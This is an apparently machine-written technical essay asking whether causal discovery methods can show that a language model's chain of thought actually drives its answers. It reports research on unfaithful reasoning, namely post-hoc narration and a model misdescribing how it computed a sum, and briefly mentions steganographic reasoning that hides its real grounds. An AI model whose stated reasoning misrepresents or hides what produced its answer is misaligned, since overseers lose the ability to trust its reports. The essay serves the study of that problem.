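# Can causal discovery from observed text show whether a model's stated reasoning drives its answers?

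## What is being asked, and the causal terms it needs

Large language models produce text one small piece at a time, and many write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they give a final answer. These steps often improve the answer, and a developer or auditor who wants to know why the model gave it can read them. Barez, Wu and colleagues estimate in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using CoT treat it as a way of interpreting the model.

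Whether stated reasoning can be used that way is partly a causal question. The reasoning may have produced the answer, or it may consist of what *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) calls "post-hoc narrations of decisions already made". Causal discovery, the branch of statistics that infers cause and effect from data without experiments, seems well suited to telling these apart because models produce so many transcripts.

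### One sum, and what "caused" means in it

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the example of adding 625126 and 542611. The reasoning goes digit by digit, starting with 6 + 1 = 7 in the ones place and 2 + 1 = 3 in the tens place, and the answer is 1167737. Q, R and A stand for the literal text of the question, the reasoning and the answer.

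"R caused A" then means that changing the reasoning while keeping the question fixed changes the answer, or at least its probability. Suppose someone rewrites the tens line as 2 + 1 = 5. If the model now answers 1167757, it was using the written digits. If it still answers 1167737, the digits came from somewhere else.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that better performance with chain of thought (CoT) does not by itself show that the text is responsible, because a model that writes more also computes more and passes through different internal states. If the text is responsible, the paper argues, changing a relevant step should systematically change the answer, equal computation without the content should not bring the same benefit, and the model's internal state should not settle on the answer before the text gets there. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist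 gives some evidence on the second point in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, noting that replacing the reasoning with a long string of identical dots does not help a model unless it has been specially trained to use them.

### How a model writes, as a set of equations

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe the loop that produces them. A neural network takes the prompt and everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program appends the token to the text and runs the network again, until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end. This is autoregressive generation. For a question with reasoning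 and an answer, *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) factors the process into two stages:

P(R, A | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

Each factor is a product over tokens. The second factor matters most here because it is conditioned on both Q and R, so the question is still in the model's context when it generates the answer.

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. In most sciences the equations are a hypothesis. For a language model they more or less describe the software, as Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, shows. The prompt tokens and a series of random numbers between 0 and 1 come from outside, and each output token is a fixed function of the earlier text and one random number. If the network gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49, a simple sampler could return "Heads" whenever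 the random number falls below 0.51. Grouping the tokens into the three variables gives:

Q = U_Q
R = f_R(Q, U_R)
A = f_A(Q, R, U_A)

U_Q stands for whatever led someone to ask this question. U_R and U_A are the random numbers that the sampler used for the reasoning and for the answer. They are independent of each other because the sampler draws a new random number at each step.

The function f_A is a network that may have billions of parameters. R is one of its inputs, but that does not show that R affects its output, so the dispute remains unsettled.

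A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another when the first is a direct cause of the second. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that a missing arrow is the stronger claim, because it rules out a direct influence that an arrow only allows for. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Causal Models* (2018) explains that whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. An arrow from Q to A means that the question affects the answer by some route other than the stated reasoning, R. If the graph also included the network's internal activations, that influence would run through them and would no longer be direct.

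### Seeing and setting

Observational data come from recording a system without disturbing it. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). In an SCM, it means replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving the other equations unchanged.

The observational and interventional probabilities can differ widely. Suppose that half the questions in a log are easy and half are hard. The model writes correct reasoning for 90 per cent of the easy questions and 30 per cent of the hard ones. It answers 95 per cent of the easy questions and 40 per cent of the hard ones correctly, and its reasoning has no effect on its answers. In the log, the answer is still correct in 81 per cent of cases with correct reasoning and 47 per cent of cases with faulty reasoning. If we instead paste correct reasoning under every question, 67.5 per cent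 of the answers are correct, and the figure is the same if we paste in faulty reasoning. In symbols, P(A correct | R correct) is 0.81, while P(A correct | do(R correct)) is 0.675.

In this example, the question's difficulty (Q) is a common cause, or confounder, of the reasoning (R) and the answer (A). It influences both, so they correlate even though neither affects the other. The correlation disappears when we look only at easy questions or only at hard ones. Statisticians then call R and A conditionally independent given Q. Conditional mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another when a third is already known, and it is zero when the two are conditionally independent given the third.

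Q can also affect A by way of R, which makes R a mediator. The total effect of a change in the question is whatever happens to the answer when the reasoning is free to change as well. The direct effect is what remains when the reasoning stays put. Pearl's illustration is a discrimination case, where the court wants to know whether an applicant's sex affected the hiring decision directly, whatever it may have done through the applicant's qualifications. For a language model, the corresponding test puts a new question q′ above reasoning r and compares the result with the old question q above the same reasoning:

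E(A | do(Q = q′), do(R = r)) − E(A | do(Q = q), do(R = r))

Here A counts as 1 if the model gives some particular answer and 0 otherwise, and E is the average.

The result can depend on which r the investigator picks. Pearl therefore also defines a natural direct effect, which averages over the reasoning that the model would have written for the old question, and a natural indirect effect, which keeps the old question and shifts only the reasoning. If no unmeasured common cause interferes, they are:

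natural direct effect = Σ_r [E(A | q′, r) − E(A | q, r)] × P(r | q)
natural indirect effect = Σ_r E(A | q, r) × [P(r | q′) − P(r | q)]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but not in general, so there may be no single number for the share of the answer that came from the reasoning. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied this scheme to CoT, and interprets a large indirect effect as the model relying more on the steps than on the problem statement.

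### Three graphs

A model continues the question (Q) from left to right, writing its reasoning (R) before its answer (A), so A cannot cause R, and R cannot cause Q. The order of writing is therefore a causal order, and only graphs whose arrows all run forward in it (order-consistent graphs) are possible. If Q influences R, three of these graphs matter.

| Graph | Independence it implies | With Q fixed, does setting R change A? | With R fixed, does setting Q change A? |
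|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: Q → R → A | Q and A, given R | Yes | No |
| Common cause: R ← Q → A | R and A, given Q | No | Yes |
| Full connection: Q → R → A and Q → A | None | Yes | Yes |

Bao and colleagues sorted models into these types by editing the reasoning or the instruction and checking whether accuracy changed. They classified GPT-3.5-Turbo as a chain on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, as full connection on multiplication, and as a common cause on addition. So on sums like the one above, that model's digit-by-digit working made no detectable difference to its answer.

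Bao and colleagues' first variable is the instruction, meaning the task description, the examples and the wording, and they hold the underlying question constant. They therefore place an answer that the model recalls straight from the question in a fourth type, "isolation", in which neither instruction nor reasoning matters. Here Q is the whole question, so that case belongs under the common cause. A missing arrow in their results means that an effect failed a significance test, so a weak effect may still exist. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) extend the method to models with a separate thinking stage in *Correlation or Causation*, and they concede that all language models are fully connected to some extent and that the truth is most likely a mixture.

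The mixture also seems to vary from question to question. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) scored how far the CoT mediates the answer and found scores near zero on almost all its items from TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions. On GSM8K, problems that needed longer intermediate computation tended to score higher than easy ones. A causal graph therefore has to describe a model on a particular kind of question, not the model in general.

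Causal discovery tries to infer the causal graph from data, usually by testing for the independences in the middle column. If A is independent of Q given R, the chain fits and the other two graphs do not, barring some special coincidence. Ordinarily this would leave several graphs possible, because A → R → Q and Q ← R → A imply exactly the same independence as the chain. Here the order of writing rules out both, because Q is written before R and so R cannot cause Q.

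As Pearl warned, every causal conclusion from observational data rests on a causal assumption that those data cannot test. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* makes this precise by proving that observational data almost always leave questions about interventions underdetermined. A language model is an unusually favourable case because its software supplies some of the missing assumptions, including the order of the variables and the source of the noise.

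### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

In statistics, the causal faithfulness assumption is that every causal link leaves a statistical dependence, so an independence in the data is a sign of a missing arrow in the causal graph. The assumption can fail if two causal paths cancel. Suppose a misleading remark in the question pushes the model directly towards answer B, but also prompts reasoning that pushes it away from B by the same amount. The remark and the answer would then look independent, although two causal paths connect them. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but opposing paths do occur. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimated the direct and indirect effects of hints planted in the prompt. For the model Qwen-3-32B, the effect through the chain of thought was consistently negative under one type of hint, so the reasoning seems to have partly suppressed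 the hint.

CoT faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer, and it is unrelated to this assumption. Barez and colleagues describe a case that shows how it differs from causation. Interpretability researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it combines a lookup for "something near 36 plus something near 60" with other addition features. When asked afterwards how it got the answer, the model described a different method from the one it had used. This explanation could not have caused the answer, because it came later, but it could still have been accurate.

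Much of the experimental literature nevertheless tests CoT faithfulness by checking for the chain Q → R → A. If the answer depends on anything besides the CoT, the CoT counts as unfaithful. nostalgebraist argues that the chain is neither necessary nor sufficient for what people care about.

A causal chain in which the answer depends only on the chain of thought (CoT) is neither necessary nor sufficient for the CoT to reflect the model's reasoning accurately. It is not necessary because the CoT may correctly transcribe reasoning that has already happened. On an easy question, the model may work out the answer internally before it writes anything. That internal reasoning is then a common cause of the CoT and the answer, and the steps in the CoT are still accurate. The chain is not sufficient because the answer may depend on information hidden in the text. The CoT might argue for an answer on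 ground B while its choice of words encodes ground C (steganography). The answer would then depend only on the CoT, as the chain requires, but readers would come away with the wrong reason for it.

nostalgebraist also doubts that the chain is even desirable. Imagine that someone takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets go just as you are about to name the main language of Paris. "Italian" would be consistent with the words before it, and "French" would be true. A model that says "French" fails the test for the chain, and it is hard to see that as a fault.

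The insufficiency half of this argument looks secure, but the other half depends on how faithfulness is defined. Barez and colleagues require a faithful CoT to be procedurally sound, causally relevant and complete, and they call an assertion irrelevant if one can negate it and still get the same answer. By that standard, an accurate transcript of an easy sum is unfaithful, because the model would get the same answer without it. The same transcript is faithful if faithfulness means reflecting what produced the answer. Under either definition, finding the graph shows whether the model used the text, but somebody still has to check whether the text means what it appears to mean.

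### What an investigator can get at

People who disagree about whether observation is enough often have different kinds of access to the model in mind. The least demanding kind is a file of logged transcripts, which is observational data in the strict sense. Differences between questions confound such data, as in the example of the easy and hard questions.

Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times. The investigator sets the question, Q, so this is an experiment on Q. The model still produces its reasoning, R, and its answer, A, in the usual way, so the evidence about the link from R to A is still observational. It is much better evidence than a log provides, because the question is fixed and only the sampler's random numbers vary.

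An investigator with access to token probabilities can read the exact probability of each next token instead of estimating it from counts. When the model wrote the preceding text itself, this is still observation, but more precise. The investigator can also measure how probable 1167737 is after reasoning that the model never wrote. This is an intervention, even if the model generates nothing, because the investigator sets R from outside. The network performs the same kind of computation in both cases, which is a large part of why people disagree about what to call the result.

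Inserting text into a model's output is an experiment, or intervention. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. If we replace "blue" with "purple" and let the model continue, the rest of the reply may change in ways unrelated to purple, because the sampler draws new random numbers. To learn what the model would have written on that occasion, we must reuse the original random numbers, and in the example the reply then mentions lavender. That reply is a counterfactual, and finding it requires more than an intervention. Even exact token probabilities don't determine it, because different sampling mechanisms can give the same probabilities but different counterfactual replies.

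The inserted text may be an off-policy edit, which is text the model would be unlikely to write itself, like the remark about Italian. In on-policy resampling, the investigator chooses only where to cut, and the model writes the replacement. This makes resampling an experiment by design, with alternatives drawn from the same distribution as observed text.

Reading a model's internal activations is also observation, but of variables that transcripts leave out. Suppose a classifier can predict the answer, 1167737, from the activations before the model has written its first line of working. That would suggest early commitment, in which the internal state fixes the answer before the model writes the reasoning that appears to derive it. To test whether that state produces the answer, the investigator has to run an experiment, overwriting the state and checking whether the answer changes.

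## Additive noise models and choosing a graph when the order is known

Most data sets, such as a table of altitudes and temperatures from weather stations, do not record which variable influences which. Much of causal discovery tries to infer that direction from the data alone, and additive noise models are one of the main tools for this. For a language model's question (Q), reasoning (R) and answer (A), the order of writing already gives the direction, so many of these methods may be unnecessary.

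### Why data alone leave several graphs

Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard criterion, which is that the graphs must link the same pairs of variables and contain the same v-structures. A v-structure is a variable with arrows from two causes that are not linked to each other.

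The chain Q → R → A and the two graphs that share its independence, A → R → Q and Q ← R → A, all have the same two links and no v-structure. Q → R ← A has a v-structure, so no other graph is equivalent to it. A fully connected graph links every pair of variables and so cannot contain a v-structure, which makes all six fully connected graphs on three variables equivalent. If Fu and colleagues are right that every language model is fully connected to some extent, independence tests that ignored the order of writing could not determine the direction of any arrow.

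More data would not show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Suppose one program draws X from P(X) and then Y from P(Y | X), while another draws Y from P(Y) and then X from P(X | Y). Their outputs would have the same joint distribution. Peters and colleagues prove more generally that if a distribution has the independences that a graph implies, some structural causal model (SCM) with that graph generates it. A fully connected graph implies no independences, so it can generate any distribution. To infer the direction from the data, an investigator has to rule out some of these SCMs in advance.

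### How additive noise gives a direction

An additive noise model (ANM) restricts the equation for the effect to

Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X.

The noise may push Y up or down, but the typical size of the push can't depend on X. This usually holds in only one direction.

In a simple linear example, X is uniform between 0 and 10, N is independent noise that is uniform between −1 and 1, and Y = X + N. The noise has the same spread at every value of X. If we instead model X as a function of Y plus noise, the spread of the residual depends on Y. When Y is 5, X can lie anywhere from 4 to 6, but when Y is −0.9, X must lie between 0 and 0.1. Only the forward model therefore has noise that is independent of its input. Peters and colleagues report that a linear model is reversible only if X and N are both Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve. LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic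 model, extends this result to many variables.

Nonlinearity also makes it possible to tell cause from effect, even when the cause and the noise are Gaussian. If Y = X² + N and X is symmetric around zero, a Y of about 4 could come from an X near 2 or near −2. The best prediction of X from Y is zero, so the residual is about 2 in size when Y is near 4 and much smaller when Y is near zero.

The linear Gaussian case is the exception. Let Y = X + N, where X and N are independent, Gaussian and have variance 1. The best backward fit is X = Y/2 + Ñ, and its residual Ñ is uncorrelated with Y. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the backward model satisfies the rule too.

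Other exceptions exist, but they require a precise match between f, the noise and the distribution of X. Peters and colleagues derive a differential equation that all three must satisfy for the direction to be ambiguous. For a given f and noise distribution, and under mild conditions, the distributions of X that satisfy it lie in a three-dimensional space, while the space of all continuous distributions has infinitely many dimensions. The direction is still identifiable in principle when the data are close to the linear Gaussian case, but the asymmetry is then slight and takes a large sample to detect.

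With more than two variables, the condition has to hold for each cause and effect when the other variables are held fixed. Peters and colleagues show why with an example in which a uniform variable X₁ influences X₂ and X₃. Both are non-Gaussian overall, but at any fixed value of X₁ the relation between them is linear and Gaussian, so the arrow between them can be reversed without changing the data.

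They also tried the idea on 86 real pairs of variables with known directions, such as altitude and temperature. For each pair they fitted a curve both ways and chose the direction whose residuals looked more independent of the supposed cause. After down-weighting near-duplicate pairs, they got 72 per cent of the decisions right, give or take 6 points, and the most confident fifth were all correct. That is well above chance, but much less reliable than knowing the order.

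### RESIT

The same paper turns the theory into an algorithm for many variables, regression with subsequent independence test (RESIT). It relies on the fact that a variable with no effects of its own has noise that is independent of every other variable. The first phase finds an order and the second removes arrows:

1. Regress each variable on all the others and measure how strongly its residuals depend on them.
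2. Put the variable with the least dependent residuals last in the order, set it aside, and repeat with the rest until one variable is left.
3. Draw an arrow from every earlier variable to every later one.
4. For each variable, try leaving out one parent (direct cause) at a time. Delete the arrow if the residuals are still independent of all earlier variables.

Peters and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which detects nonlinear dependence as well as correlation. With unlimited data and a perfect independence test, RESIT finds the correct graph for any ANM that meets their conditions.

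Given data on altitude, temperature and hours of sunshine from 349 German weather stations, RESIT correctly identified altitude as a cause of the other two variables. It also drew an arrow from temperature to sunshine, although Peters and colleagues think the effect of sunshine on temperature should be stronger.

With finite samples, the second phase is less reliable than the first. In simulations by Peters and colleagues with 15 linearly related variables and 500 samples, RESIT's graphs were on average 51 edges away from the true graph, only slightly better than the 58 for random graphs. But RESIT's graphs implied a wrong effect of intervening for an average of 18 pairs of variables, compared with about 58 for random guessing. Peters and colleagues attribute this difference to imperfect pruning. A superfluous arrow distorts predicted effects less than a reversed one, so these results are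 consistent with graphs that have a good order but far too many arrows. Superfluous arrows are still a problem for testing whether R → A exists at all, because one of them could be R → A itself.

Independence tests are also awkward for choosing a graph because, as Nowzohour and Bühlmann (2016) point out in *Score-based causal learning in additive noise models*, they can only reject independence, which is what the investigator hopes to establish. They instead score each graph by how probable the observed data are under its best-fitting ANM, minus a penalty for each arrow. The fitted model assumes independent noise, so a graph that violates this assumption scores badly. Scoring was about a hundred times faster than testing. Huang and Zhou (2025), in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach*, also compare likelihoods, but only for links that an equivalence class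 leaves undirected, one link at a time.

### Finding an order, then pruning

RESIT is one of several order-based methods. Rolland, Cevher and colleagues (2022) explain in *Score Matching Enables Causal Discovery of Nonlinear Additive Noise Models* that these methods are appealing because there are far fewer orders than graphs, and because no combination of arrows can form a loop once the order is fixed.

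Causal additive models use the size of the residuals to choose the order. Morville and Park (2025), in *Causal additive models with smooth backfitting*, write each variable as

X_j = Σ_k g_jk(X_k) + ε_j,

where the sum runs over the parents of X_j, each g_jk is a nonlinear curve and ε_j is Gaussian noise. For each candidate order, the method predicts every variable from those before it and adds up the logarithms of the residual variances. The true order, or any order compatible with the true graph, gives the smallest total. The method then deletes each arrow whose curve is flat.

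By summing the effects of Q and R, that equation assumes additive effects as well as additive noise, which rules out interactions. Suppose Q and R are independent fair coin flips and A records whether they match. Q and R together determine A, but neither predicts it alone, so a function of Q plus a function of R can't represent the relationship. Q and R would also interact if the relevance of the reasoning depended on the question.

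Rolland and colleagues find the order from the shape of the joint distribution. Their method, SCORE, uses the gradient of the log-density, which statisticians call the score (it has nothing to do with the scores that rank graphs). Write s_j for the slope of ln p(x) in the direction of variable j. If j has no effects in the graph, x_j appears in only one term of the log-density, −(x_j − f_j)² / 2σ_j², where f_j depends on its parents and σ_j² is its noise variance. Differentiating twice gives

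∂s_j/∂x_j = −1/σ_j²,

which is the same at every data point. If j does have effects, their equations add terms that vary from point to point, because the functions are nonlinear. SCORE therefore estimates this second derivative at every sample, puts the variable for which it varies least at the end of the order, removes that variable and repeats. It then prunes the arrows as causal additive models do.

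### Giving up strict identifiability

All these methods get their guarantee by restricting the kinds of process they allow. A model class is strictly identifiable if no two graphs in it can produce the same distribution. The guarantee no longer holds when the real process is outside the class, for instance because the noise grows with the cause. Morville and Park extend their method to that case, but any such extension still needs some restriction.

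Dhir, Sedgwick and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Bayesian Model Selection for Multivariate Causal Discovery*, accept a small risk of error instead. They allow flexible functions and noise that need not be additive, so X → Y and Y → X may fit the data equally well at their best settings. They then compare the graphs by marginal likelihood, the probability of the data D averaged over all settings θ of the model, weighted by a prior π:

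P(D | G) = ∫ P(D | θ, G) π(θ | G) dθ

Under the prior, the mechanism that generates the cause is independent of the mechanism that turns cause into effect, so learning about one gives no information about the other. If we rewrite the same model with Y first and X given Y, the two sets of parameters generally become dependent. A model that starts from Y with its own independent priors therefore gives the same data a different marginal likelihood. Both directions can fit the data, but one usually explains them more simply. Linear Gaussian models with standardised variables are an exception here too.

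Dhir and colleagues define the probability of error as the chance that data generated from one graph's model give another graph a higher score. This probability falls to zero with unlimited data if the model is strictly identifiable, and equals the error rate of random guessing if the model provides no information about the graph.

They estimated this probability by generating 30 three-variable data sets of 1,000 samples each from their own model and scoring all 25 possible graphs. This exhaustive search made few errors. A faster version that searches over graphs continuously made more, but remained competitive with other methods.

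They then used 50 variables with about 200 arrows, and generated the data with random neural networks that took noise as an input, so the noise was not additive. Their method beat causal additive models, SCORE and the other methods they tried, especially on the number of wrong arrows. SDCD also uses flexible functions and the same device for preventing loops, but it relies on ordinary likelihood. It did worse, which suggests that the Bayesian score itself helped. Their method also did better than the others on ten simulated gene-expression data sets with 20 variables each.

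The three-variable result shows a low error rate when the assumed model is right, and the larger simulations suggest that the approach tolerates some mismatch between the model and the data. Neither covers hidden common causes, which Dhir and colleagues assume are absent.

### Choosing parents when the order is given

The order of writing fixes the direction of every possible arrow between Q, R and A, and direction is the main thing that assuming additive noise helps to identify. Equivalent graphs link the same pairs of variables, so at most one graph in an equivalence class fits the order. We therefore don't need to restrict the equations to choose between equivalent graphs, or risk getting the direction wrong.

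Once the order of the variables is known, we only have to decide which arrows exist. With n variables there are n(n−1)/2 possible arrows, each present or absent, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible graphs, as Toth, Knoll and colleagues (2024) note in *Effective Bayesian Causal Inference via Structural Marginalisation and Autoregressive Orders*. For seven variables, knowing the order reduces the number of possible graphs from 1,138,779,265 to 2,097,152.

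Even the second number is much larger than the number of candidates an investigator has to score. The likelihood is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents, and the usual penalties also add up variable by variable. Because the order is known, no choice of parents can create a loop, so the best parents for each variable can be found separately. For seven variables, this means scoring only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 parent sets and combining the best set for each variable into a graph. The number of sets still roughly doubles with each new variable, so Toth and colleagues cap the number of parents. With 100 sentences in order and at most two parents each, there are 166,750 sets to score.

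A known order also weakens what the investigator must assume about cancelling effects. In an example of a type that Peters and colleagues discuss, with Q, R and A as numerical variables,

R = Q + N_R
A = R − Q + N_A

Substituting the first equation into the second gives A = N_R + N_A, so Q and A are independent even though Q affects A along two paths. This independence violates the causal faithfulness assumption. Without a known order, the data would also fit Q → R ← A, in which the answer causes the reasoning. With the order, regressing A on Q and R gives coefficients of −1 and 1, so the graph includes arrows from both to A. Recovering the graph from a known order requires only causal minimality, a weaker assumption under which each variable still depends on each of its parents when the other parents are known. Minimality holds here if R varies when Q is fixed.

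Now take binary variables and 1,000 independent transcripts. The question (Q) is easy or hard, the reasoning (R) is correct or faulty, and the answer (A) is right or wrong. Q has no parents, R can have Q as a parent or none, and A can have Q, R, both or neither, so there are 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 possible graphs. Suppose the graph already includes Q → A and the investigator must decide whether to add R → A.

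The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores each option as

ln L − (k/2) ln n,

where L is the highest likelihood that the option can reach, k is its number of parameters and n is now the number of samples. It is a rough approximation to the log marginal likelihood, and minimum description length methods make a similar trade between fit and complexity. If A depends only on Q, the model needs two parameters: the probability of a right answer to an easy question and to a hard one. If A depends on R as well, it needs four. The two extra parameters cost (2/2) × ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

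The best log-likelihood for A equals −n times the uncertainty (entropy) that remains about A once its parents are known. Adding R reduces that uncertainty by the conditional mutual information, I(R; A | Q), as estimated from the same samples. The gain is therefore

1,000 × I(R; A | Q).

The second column of the table illustrates an effect of each size, assuming that half the reasoning is correct for both kinds of question.

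| I(R; A \| Q) in nats | Right answers after correct and after faulty reasoning | Gain | Penalty | R → A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60% and 40% | 20 | 6.9 | Kept |
| 0.005 | 55% and 45% | 5 | 6.9 | Dropped |

The dropped arrow may well be real. A gap of ten percentage points is not negligible, and a conventional likelihood-ratio test on the same data would give a p-value of about 0.007. BIC is stricter by design, and if R had no effect, it would add the arrow only about once in 1,000 such samples. With 2,000 transcripts and the same estimate, the gain would be 10 nats against a penalty of 7.6, and BIC would keep the arrow. An omitted arrow means that the sample did not justify two more parameters, and the size of the possible effect still needs reporting.

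### Hidden common causes and other violations

This calculation assumes that Q captures everything that influences both the reasoning and the answer. In the earlier log, difficulty drives both and the reasoning has no effect. If the investigator has recorded the difficulty, the true conditional mutual information is zero and BIC will almost always leave out R → A. If not, R and A share about 0.065 nats. Over 1,000 transcripts, adding the arrow would then raise the log-likelihood by about 65, against a penalty of 3.5 for the extra parameter. BIC would wrongly add the arrow by a wide margin, and knowing that R came before A would not prevent the error.

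Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching*, tested how 11 methods cope when such assumptions fail. They used more than 60,000 simulated data sets, some with hidden common causes, measurement error, cancelling effects or samples that depended on earlier samples. Most methods performed markedly worse. In densely connected graphs of 20 variables, with hidden causes behind about a fifth of the pairs, only SCORE and two related methods could still find a reliable order. These three could not reliably choose the edges, however, because the statistical tests could not distinguish spurious correlations from real links.

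These results are discouraging for work on transcripts. Finding the order held up best, but a transcript already gives the order. We would still have to choose the arrows, which is the step that failed. The simulations used continuous variables and left out methods designed for sequences, so the error rates may not carry over. Even so, no pruning method can remove a false arrow if the data that would expose it were never recorded.

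When the variables are numerical, an investigator can still use additive noise as a check by fitting only the forward equation and testing whether the residuals are independent of the earlier variables. In the weather data, the test for temperature gave a p-value of 0.012. Peters and colleagues suggest that this could be due to a hidden cause, possibly geographical location, to feedback between sunshine and temperature, or to noise that isn't additive. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it wouldn't detect a hidden cause with linear Gaussian effects.

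In the binary example, the investigator can't even detect a misfit, because a full table of probabilities for A given Q and R can reproduce any pattern in the data. The investigator would have to measure the difficulty or sample the same question many times.

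## The case for reading causes from the model's own probabilities

In the log of easy and hard questions, the reasoning seemed to affect the answer because nobody had recorded the difficulty. With a language model, an investigator can record nearly everything that matters. If the weights, prompt and sampler settings stay the same, runs differ only in the sampler's random numbers, which affect later text only through the tokens they select. An answer should then have the same probability after a given text whether the model wrote that text or someone inserted it. If so, an investigator can use the model's own probabilities to determine the effect of inserting the text.

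### Why the whole text is enough

Let S be the whole text before the answer, meaning the question and the reasoning together. The answer is

A = f_A(S, U_A),

where U_A again stands for the sampler's random numbers. For any text s that the model can write,

P(A = a | S = s) = P(f_A(s, U_A) = a | S = s)
= P(f_A(s, U_A) = a)
= P(A = a | do(S = s)).

The first line replaces S with its value. The second line drops the condition because the sampler draws new random numbers for the answer, which makes U_A independent of S. The third line is the definition of an intervention.

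The network's internal activations influence both the reasoning and the answer, but they are not a hidden common cause, because the preceding text determines them. Chatzi and colleagues describe current language models as "stateless", meaning that at each step the network computes its output from the text so far. Programs usually store activations from earlier tokens to save time, but recomputing them from the same text would give the same values. Two runs can therefore have different activations only if the sampler has drawn different tokens. Even if activations fix the answer early, they depend only on text that is already in S.

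It follows that, for a question q, the effect of replacing reasoning r′ with reasoning r is

P(a | q, r) − P(a | q, r′).

The arrow R → A exists for that question if this difference is non-zero for some answer and some pair of texts. Suppose a model adding 625126 and 542611 usually writes 2 + 1 = 3 in the tens place but occasionally writes 2 + 1 = 5. Comparing the probability of 1167737 after each transcript gives the effect of swapping one for the other, without anyone having to edit the text. If the transcripts also differ elsewhere, the comparison gives the combined effect of all the differences.

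The same argument works for a single token. When runs share the same text up to some point and then split because the sampler drew different tokens, the difference in how often they end in 1167737 is the total effect of that token, including its effect on the rest of the reasoning. Measuring the direct effect requires the same later text after both tokens, and the model may almost never write that text after one of them.

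The pieces can also be longer than a token. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) defines structural causal models (SCMs) whose variables are whole strings. We can therefore divide a transcript into tokens, sentences or just Q, R and A, as long as the pieces cover all the text.

For a one-token answer, the network computes P(a | q, r) exactly in a single pass. Averaging over all the reasoning the model might have written still requires sampling, because there are too many possible texts to sum over.

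### When the two probabilities differ

Conditioning on only part of the text can reintroduce a common cause. Suppose a model starts its reasoning with "Clearly" in half its runs and "Hmm" in the rest. After "Clearly", it gets the key step right 90 per cent of the time and the answer right 80 per cent of the time. After "Hmm", those rates are 50 and 40 per cent. In both cases, the content of the step has no effect on whether the answer is right.

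An investigator who records only whether the step was correct will find that the answer is right 66 per cent of the time after a correct step and 47 per cent after a faulty one. Setting the step from outside would give 60 per cent in both cases. The gap appears because the first word, which the investigator did not record, affects both the step and the answer.

*A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation* (2022) addresses a similar problem for text attributes. A latent variable z influences both the attribute a and the text x, so p(x | a) differs from p(x | do(a)). The method therefore draws z from its overall distribution, whatever the attribute, and then generates the text from a and z. In the example above, this gives "Clearly" and "Hmm" equal weight, and the result is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 per cent. The calculation is easy here because the first word is in the transcript, whereas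 z in the paper is unobserved and the method has to learn an approximation to it.

Hidden text is harder to deal with. If a service shows users only a summary of the reasoning, the omitted text can influence both the summary and the answer. Hidden instructions are a possible common cause only if they vary between runs. Pooling transcripts from many prompts creates the same problem as mixing easy and hard questions, unless the investigator also conditions on the full text of each prompt.

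Filtering transcripts can create a dependence between reasoning and answers where there was none. Suppose that half the reasoning is correct, and that half the answers are right regardless of the reasoning. If someone deletes every transcript in which both are wrong, the answer will be right in half the remaining transcripts with correct reasoning and in all of those with faulty reasoning, so faulty reasoning will appear to help. An investigator with access to the network can avoid this by computing the probabilities directly, because deleting transcripts doesn't change the network.

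The sampler also affects what a log can show. Simmons's model of token generation covers top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling, which draws from the most likely tokens up to a total probability of p. Both make some texts impossible to generate, so no log can show what the model would do after them. Simmons excludes beam search, in which a program develops several drafts at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability. In beam search, whether a piece of reasoning survives depends partly on what follows it, so the frequencies in a log no longer match the network's token probabilities.

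### From next-token probabilities to a causal graph

The derivation explains what the probabilities mean, but an investigator still needs a way to turn them into a graph. Hugo Math (2026), of BMW, proposes one in *SEQ2CAUSE*. The method, seq2cause, is designed for sequences of discrete events, such as the fault codes a car records before a breakdown. It takes a model of the same type as a language model, trained to predict the next event, and uses its predictions to test whether one event causes another or causes an outcome such as a failure. It can do this for a single sequence or a whole collection.

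The basic test asks whether knowing that event E occurred changes the forecast of a target T, given the earlier history x. It estimates the conditional mutual information,

I(T; E | history) = average of D(P(T | e, x) ‖ P(T | x)),

where e records whether E occurred and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose that fires occur 20 per cent of the time, and that smoke follows half of them and never appears otherwise. The forecast of smoke is 10 per cent before we know about the fire, 50 per cent if there was one and zero if there wasn't. The average divergence is about 0.19 nats, so the method would draw an arrow. If the forecast never changed, the result would be zero.

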